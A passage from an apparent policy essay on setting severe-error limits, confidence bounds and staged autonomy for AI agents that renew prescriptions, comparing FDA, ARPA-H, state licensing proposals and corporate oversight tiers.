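Developers of other agents do something similar. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven of 35 participants said they limited their agent's autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise its actions. One agent asks before it deletes a policy. Some participants designed actions that users could undo. Few medical decisions are fully reversible, but a 30-day renewal exposes a patient to a mistake for less time than a 90-day one. A delay before the prescription goes out would also give someone a chance to cancel it.

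These rules work best when they rely on a fact already in the record. A rule that excludes pregnant patients protects only those whose pregnancy the agent knows about. Rules also hand over every easy case in the excluded class along with the hard ones. Syed and Yasaei note that refusing to silence alarms with missing signals would have little downside, but they call it "a policy decision rather than a statistical one".

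### Confident errors

The main weakness of selective prediction is that an agent won't hand over a stop case it doesn't recognize. If it never asks about bruises, it may give a patient with internal bleeding the same low risk score as a healthy patient.

Language models are often confident when they are wrong. When Badshah and colleagues accepted every verdict in which the judge was at least 90% confident, 18 to 25% of those verdicts on MT-Bench were wrong. Asking the judges to state their confidence worked no better, since a correct verdict got a higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. These were older models, and the confidence of newer ones may be more reliable. But *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tested models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, found that overconfident models carried out decisions they should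 have handed over, and that confidence varied even within a model family.

In that study, the agent compares the expected harm from an error with the burden of asking a person. If a miss is as bad as 500 needless reviews, the agent should hand over any case where the chance of a miss exceeds 0.2%. An agent that estimates the chance at 0.1% when it is really 1% will act alone on cases with five times the allowed risk.

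A better confidence score helps with some of these errors. Badshah and colleagues showed each judge the two answers in both orders and averaged its preferences, which exposed verdicts that depended on the order. On MT-Bench, a correct verdict then got higher confidence than an incorrect one 69 to 78% of the time. Rewording the patient's answers could similarly expose renewal decisions that depend on phrasing, but it wouldn't reveal a drug interaction the agent has never learned about.

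Calibration can limit the harm even from errors like these, because it counts them however confident the agent is. Suppose patients with unreported bruises make up 0.3% of the requests at every risk score. Then no threshold can bring the severe-error rate below 0.3%. If the limit is 0.1%, a large enough calibration set will show that the agent isn't fit to act alone on any of these requests. This works only if the panel that labels the calibration cases has information beyond the agent's own interview. Otherwise the panel will label those renewals as correct, and the method will certify a threshold that allows them.

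After launch, physicians who see only the cases the agent hands over will never see the errors it makes with high confidence. To find those errors, they have to review a random sample of its high-confidence cases.

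## A gate based on limits for severe errors

A regulator could let an agent act alone if tests showed that it rarely makes severe errors, rather than if it matched experts at some rate. Before the test, the regulator would set the highest rate of severe errors it would tolerate for one class of action, and the agent would pass only if the results ruled out a higher rate. The American College of Physicians asked for part of this in its letter to Utah's medical board. It wanted evaluations to check whether the AI misses clinically significant issues or wrongly approves or denies refills, as well as whether it reaches the same result as a clinician.

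### The procedure

For prescription renewals, the procedure could have seven steps:

1. Define the class of action narrowly enough that its cases carry similar risks. "Renew a blood-pressure pill for an adult for up to 90 days" is a usable class, but "renew prescriptions" is too broad.
2. Write a severity scale with examples. Here, a severe error is a renewal that could put the patient in the hospital or kill them if nobody stepped in. Two graders who don't work for the developer grade every miss, and the worse grade counts if they differ.
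3. Set three limits: on severe errors among the renewals the agent would issue alone, on the share of dangerous requests it misses, and on the share of harmless requests it stops. Publish them, with the number of attempts allowed, before anyone sees results.
4. Collect a random sample of real requests and a separate, enriched set of dangerous ones.
5. Have two physicians decide each case without seeing the agent's decision or each other's, and have a third settle any disagreement.
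6. Calculate the upper confidence bound of each error rate. The agent passes only if all three bounds are below their limits.
7. Widen the agent's autonomy in stages, and withdraw it when a trigger fixed in advance occurs.

The limit on false alarms is there because an agent could meet the other two by handing over every request.

Having three limits doesn't require a stricter test of each one, because the agent must meet them all. If an agent exceeds any limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. Extra attempts do require a stricter test. If the developer gets two attempts, the 5% can be split evenly between them, so the bounds in each attempt need 97.5% confidence.

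### Agent B takes the test twice

Agent B catches 80% of dangerous requests and wrongly stops 1.2% of harmless ones. Suppose its developer wants it to renew prescriptions for all oral drugs on its own. The regulator allows two attempts and sets the limits at 1 severe error per 1,000 renewals, 10% of dangerous requests missed and 3% of harmless requests stopped. Agent B fails because it misses 20% of dangerous requests, and the developer applies again for blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs only.

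| | All oral drugs | Blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Stop cases among them | 50 | 36 |
| Misses | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms | 60 | 72 |
| **Percent agreement** | **98.6%** | **98.7%** |
| **Kappa** | **0.53** | **0.43** |
| Renewals the agent would have issued | 4,900 | 5,898 |
| Severe errors among them | 4 | 1 |
| Severe-error rate (upper bound), limit 0.1% | 0.08% (0.21%) | 0.02% (0.09%) |
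| Misses among 200 dangerous requests (upper bound), limit 10% | 15% (21%) | 4% (8%) |
| False-alarm rate (upper bound), limit 3% | 1.2% (1.6%) | 1.2% (1.5%) |
| **Result** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

In the first test, agent B's observed severe-error rate was 0.08%, which is below the limit. But an agent with a true rate of 0.21% could also have produced so few severe errors, so the test didn't show that agent B meets the limit. A larger sample might have shown that it does.

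The enriched set gives a clearer reason to keep the physicians. In that set, agent B missed 24 of the 80 dangerous anticoagulant requests and 6 of the 120 other dangerous requests. In the random sample, three of the four severe errors involved anticoagulants. The fourth involved a patient on lithium who had started a new blood-pressure pill.

The developer needs new cases for the second test and can't just rescore the first sample without the other drugs. With enough drug groups to choose from, some will have no severe errors by luck. The first sample also contained only about 2,000 requests for blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs, so even with no severe errors among them, the upper bound on their severe error rate would be about 0.19%.

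Neither agreement measure would have shown that the agent passed on one drug class and failed on the other. Percent agreement was a tenth of a point higher for the safer drugs, and kappa was lower because stop cases are rarer among them. A regulator who relied on kappa would have preferred the agent's record on the class it failed.

In the second test's one severe error, the agent renewed lisinopril for a patient who had mentioned a swollen lip, a possible sign of a reaction that can block the airway. The developer can add a fixed rule that every such patient is handed over. This rule can only turn renewals into handovers, so it can't add misses, and the test result still holds.

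Passing this test is hard even for a good agent. With about 5,900 renewals, the limit allows one severe error. An agent that makes a severe error once in 10,000 renewals would pass 88% of the time, but an agent that makes a severe error once in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass only 21% of the time.

The test is also expensive. Having two physicians read each case blind costs $25 per case, so the two attempts cost $285,000. A physician's one-minute check of a recommendation costs $2.50, so agent B would have to issue 114,000 renewals without that check to recover that cost. If blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs make up 40% of requests, a service with 300,000 requests a year would reach that number in about a year.

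### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

After passing, agent B could start by issuing 30-day renewals, and physicians could check each of the first 2,000 within a day. It could then issue 90-day renewals while physicians check a random 10%. The permission would expire after a year unless the regulator extended it.

Several events should reduce the agent's autonomy without anyone having to call a meeting:

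- After one severe error, the agent hands over all similar requests until someone has found the cause.
- After two severe errors in a block of 1,000 audited renewals, the whole class returns to prior review.
- After a model update, physicians review every request that the new version decides differently.
- If the audit falls more than a week behind, the agent stops acting alone until physicians catch up.

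The rule of two errors in 1,000 is deliberately set to withdraw autonomy on less evidence than the test required to grant it. An agent that makes a severe error once in 10,000 renewals has only a 0.5% chance of triggering the rule in a given block of 1,000, while one that has deteriorated to 1 in 200 has a 96% chance. The audit would have to find four severe errors in 1,000 to show with 95% confidence that the agent exceeded the 0.1% limit.

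An audit also isn't blind if physicians see only renewals that the agent issued, because they know what it decided. Mixing in some requests that the agent handed over, without saying which is which, fixes this.

### What agreement is still good for

Percent agreement and kappa are useful before the test, when the physicians are learning to apply the criteria. Suppose two of them decide 100 practice cases and their kappa is 0.45. If most of their disagreements are about blood tests that are a month or two overdue, the instructions probably don't specify how late is too late. The regulator can fix that in the instructions before paying for 5,000 cases.

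Disagreements are also the most useful cases to discuss, because either the physician or the agent may have identified a danger that the other missed. A kappa near zero can rule out an agent without the expense of a full test. A sudden fall in agreement after an update is a reason to investigate, but steady agreement doesn't rule out a problem.

### Federal plans for autonomous medical AI

The closest official proposal to this procedure is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper. The FDA is using it to collect comments, and it is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper rates each function by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI that prescribes antibiotics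 for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

Developers would test the device on a set of benchmarks and then confirm its performance in a clinical setting, for example through shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real cases without affecting care. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), developers would fix the methods and acceptance criteria in advance, and the people who judge the answers would be independent of both the company and the developer of the underlying model. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency sees both too little and too much escalation as possible safety problems. This approach fits a severe-error gate well, but the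 FDA's paper does not specify the numbers, and the agency is asking the public how to set sample sizes.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with device clearance, strongly favors this, because a study before launch tests one version on one population, while monitoring continues as both change. That is a good argument for monitoring, but a random audit misses most rare errors and finds the others only after patients have received the drug, so accepting more uncertainty before release makes more sense for vitamin E than for apixaban.

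The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds medical research for the US government, has set numerical limits on serious errors. Its *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) invites companies to build an agent that manages heart patients and can change their prescriptions. The agent's serious error rate must be below 5% by the end of the first year and below 3% by the end of the second. By then, more than 95% of its actions must also be appropriate, and it must do no worse than cardiologists at diagnosis and treatment. A partner chosen by the government runs the tests.

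Counting serious errors separately improves on an agreement rate. But the table of targets doesn't include confidence bounds. If the agent made 2 serious errors with 100 simulated patients, it would meet the 3% target, although its true rate could be about 6%. ARPA-H doesn't intend these targets as permission to treat the public. The company must also seek FDA authorization, and health systems will then randomly assign patients to the agent or to usual care and compare hospital admissions and deaths.

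The program also funds a second AI to supervise the first, so that clinicians no longer have to approve each output. The supervisor must eventually show more than 95% "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent". If that means the share of outputs it judges correctly, and 3% of outputs are wrong, a supervisor that called every output accurate would score 97% and pass, for the same reason that agent A scored 99%.

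IDx-DR, an older device that the FDA cleared in 2018, shows that separate error rates are practical. It screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI/ML SaMD Guidance* reports that it had about 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity in trials with 900 patients. The device's task is much narrower than a heart agent's, so a trial can cover it more completely.

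### Proposals to license AI

Some health-policy researchers want to license clinical AI the way states license physicians. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) raised the idea in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* while Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe without human sign-off. Their version, described in CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead*, would require an AI to meet minimum performance thresholds for its scope of practice, train under supervision and take regular tests afterwards.

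Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more detailed framework in 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that an AI for a rural clinic would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam. It would then work under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. Its license would cover a defined scope and last one or two years.

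The narrow scope and the expiry date are sensible. But an exam score is an average over questions, so an AI could score above the median while always missing one dangerous interaction. The supervised period could reveal that, but if "adequate performance" means agreement with the clinicians who review the cases, the license still depends on agreement with experts.

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is a model state bill for licensing AI providers. New providers would hold a provisional license for at least two years, unless the regulator agreed to convert it sooner. To get a full license, they would have to do at least as well as a reasonably prudent human professional. The regulator could set benchmarks for false positives and false negatives, require physicians to review a number of early cases, and suspend a license if performance drifted. The American Legislative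 Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model laws, has posted a version called the *Clinical AI Services Act* on its website. That version is a draft submitted by a member, and it becomes official policy only if ALEC's board approves it.

The bill presumes that AI services are authorized unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. If the regulator misses its deadline, usually 90 days, the applicant gets a temporary license by swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. When nobody knows the error rate, the missing data therefore count in the agent's favor, whereas they would count against it under a severe-error gate that uses an upper confidence bound. This gives developers less reason to look for rare errors under the bill.

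It also exempts some patients from limits on where the AI operates and how many people it treats. Patients with severe or multiple chronic conditions can use the AI anywhere in the state if they consent and a physician attests to their condition. These patients may have the most to gain, but a missed interaction is also most dangerous for them.

### What companies do with software agents

Companies that use AI agents to write and run software face a similar decision. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises them to sort actions into three tiers:

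- An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone.
- It may take medium-risk actions if it notifies an operator.
- It needs a person's explicit approval for high-risk or irreversible actions.

Software outside the agent enforces the tiers before an action takes place. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. AWS's coding tool Kiro has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, and an autopilot mode for trusted workflows.

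Sorting by reversibility is a good first step because it needs no data on errors. But the guidance doesn't give an error rate at which a workflow becomes "trusted". The Princeton University website for the agent-reliability research by Rabanser and colleagues recommends incident reporting and minimum thresholds for consistency and safety that agents must meet before they go into production.

Many companies use automated tests for this decision. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey that the technology publication VentureBeat ran in August 2026. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already allowed some changes to live software based on automated evaluation alone, usually for specific low-risk agents, and another 24% were building systems to allow it within a year. Together these groups made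 up 56% of respondents, down from 75% in July. The share who expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The drop may be smaller than it looks. The 140 August respondents were a self-selected group of readers and panel members, and different people answered in July. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and real use is unlikely to have nearly doubled that quickly. The groups probably differed in ways that affected both answers. However, Plumb notes that willingness to skip human review also fell from 88% to 61% among people with final say over AI purchases.

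Of the respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% had seen at least one AI agent or feature pass testing and then fail a customer within the past year. If each release had a 5% chance of failing a customer, a company with 20 releases a year would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, so the 61% doesn't mean that most tested agents fail. Machine Learning Times describes an earlier survey in the series, in which only one respondent in 20 fully trusted automated evaluation. The weakness respondents cited most was that it didn't match real-world outcomes.

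### Delay also harms people

A gate that takes 6,000 cases to pass can keep a useful agent from people who have no good alternative. Nearly half of US counties have no practicing cardiologist, according to ARPA-H. The Cicero Institute calls delaying solutions to staff shortages and long waits for care "a choice to maintain these harms".

Delay can do more harm than the agent's errors. Suppose 3% of patients wait so long for a renewal that they miss doses, and 2% of those patients are hospitalized, which is 6 admissions per 10,000 patients. If one in ten severe errors leads to an admission, an agent with a severe-error rate of 0.1% causes 1 admission per 10,000, and an agent with a rate of 0.5% still causes only 5. If the agent would end the waiting, a limit of 0.1% is too strict for these patients.

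This argument justifies a looser limit where people go without care, but not skipping the test. When a patient's physician would approve the renewal the same day, the agent prevents hardly any missed doses, so it offers little benefit to offset its errors. Testing also doesn't have to interrupt the service, because the agent can interview patients while physicians still approve each renewal. To set the limit, a state would need to know how often late renewals cause patients to miss doses, and pharmacies' refill records could help it estimate this.

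A stronger version of the objection is that human review makes care worse. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, a JAMA article from August 2026 argues that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosing, prescribing and managing chronic disease, and that it may do better alone than with a physician checking it. Its authors include Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health-technology executive Neal Khosla. Many practicing physicians disagree. Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Emanuel thinks health systems should already be discussing how to use and pay for such AI.

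If this claim about renewals is right, a severe-error gate should suit renewals much better than an agreement gate, which penalizes an agent for correcting physicians. But a better average isn't enough, because it can hide dangerous errors that the agent makes consistently in certain kinds of cases.

### Small deployments can't gather enough cases

The Doctronic pilot completed fewer than 600 refill requests from January through September 2026, according to figures KUER published. At that pace, it would need more than seven years to reach 6,000, and a single clinic would often need longer.

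A service that small also gains little from dropping prior review. Checking 800 renewals a year takes a physician about 13 hours and costs $2,000, far less than the test. The objection is stronger when a clinic has no physician available for even those 13 hours, though a physician elsewhere could do the checks remotely.

Small services can pool their cases if they use the same version of the agent for the same class of action and check that patients and records don't differ too much between sites. The FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain test cases and run parts of the assessment, which would spread the cost of the enriched set across many developers. A small service can also choose a narrower goal, such as letting the agent send reminders or request overdue blood tests by itself.

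### Human experts aren't held to such limits

No state requires new physicians to prove that they make fewer than one severe error in 1,000 renewals. Many physicians might fail such a test, and it can seem unfair to hold software to a stricter standard.

One reason to demand more of an agent than of a physician is that an agent can repeat the same error across a whole state. A physician has also had years of supervised training and can lose their license, though the same might eventually be true of an AI provider.

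A fairer response is to measure the physicians too and base the limit on their record. The model bill's prudent professional is such a standard, as is the "median clinician" that the FDA suggests as one possible comparison. Blinded double reading already records what each physician decided alone, but those physicians shouldn't be scored against an answer they helped to set, because an error both made would count as correct. A separate panel would have to judge both the physicians and the agent.

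Comparing two rare error rates takes even more cases than testing one against a fixed limit. Suppose the physicians and the agent both make severe errors in 0.1% of requests, independently of each other. A study would need roughly 26,000 requests to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the agent's rate is less than double the physicians'. Until someone does such a study, nobody will know whether a limit of 0.1% is stricter or looser than current practice.

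### Tolerable rates are political choices

No experiment can show that one severe error in 1,000 renewals is acceptable and two are not. People who depend on anticoagulants, people who can't find a doctor and the companies that sell the agents will prefer different limits.

An agreement gate also sets a limit on severe errors, but nobody has to defend that limit. Legion Health's second gate in Utah allows nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. All nine could be renewals for patients in serious danger, so the gate permits an observed severe-error rate of up to 0.9%. Some officials might accept that rate for antidepressants, but there is no sign that anyone asked them.

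Evidence can show the consequences of each limit. With 100,000 renewals a year, a limit of 0.1% allows up to 100 severe errors. If one in ten of those errors leads to a hospital admission, that means up to 10 admissions a year. A public body can weigh that harm against the missed doses the agent would prevent.

### When percent agreement is enough

Percent agreement is a reasonable test when about half the cases call for each answer, both kinds of error do about the same amount of harm, people can easily undo a wrong action, and the reviewers decide without seeing the agent's answer.

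An agent might send each bug report to one of two engineering teams, each of which should get about half. Either team loses a few minutes when it gets a misdirected report, and it can forward the report. If engineers sort 400 reports without seeing the agent's choices and the agent agrees with them on 95%, the company can safely let it sort the rest alone.

The balance between the two answers matters because it limits what a high agreement rate can hide. If the experts are right, then

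highest possible miss rate = (1 − agreement) / prevalence

With 95% agreement and a prevalence of 50%, the agent can have missed at most 10% of either team's cases, even if all its errors went the same way. With agent B's 98.6% agreement and a prevalence of 1%, the formula gives 140%, so the agreement rate alone can't rule out that agent B missed every stop case.

If most cases have the same correct answer, or one kind of error does more harm than the other, the company can report the two error rates separately. If reviewers have seen the agent's answers, the company can have them judge a new sample with the answers hidden. Irreversible actions are harder to deal with, and they aren't always easy to recognize. Engineers can restore the previous version of a program in minutes, but that won't recall the emails the faulty version sent to customers.
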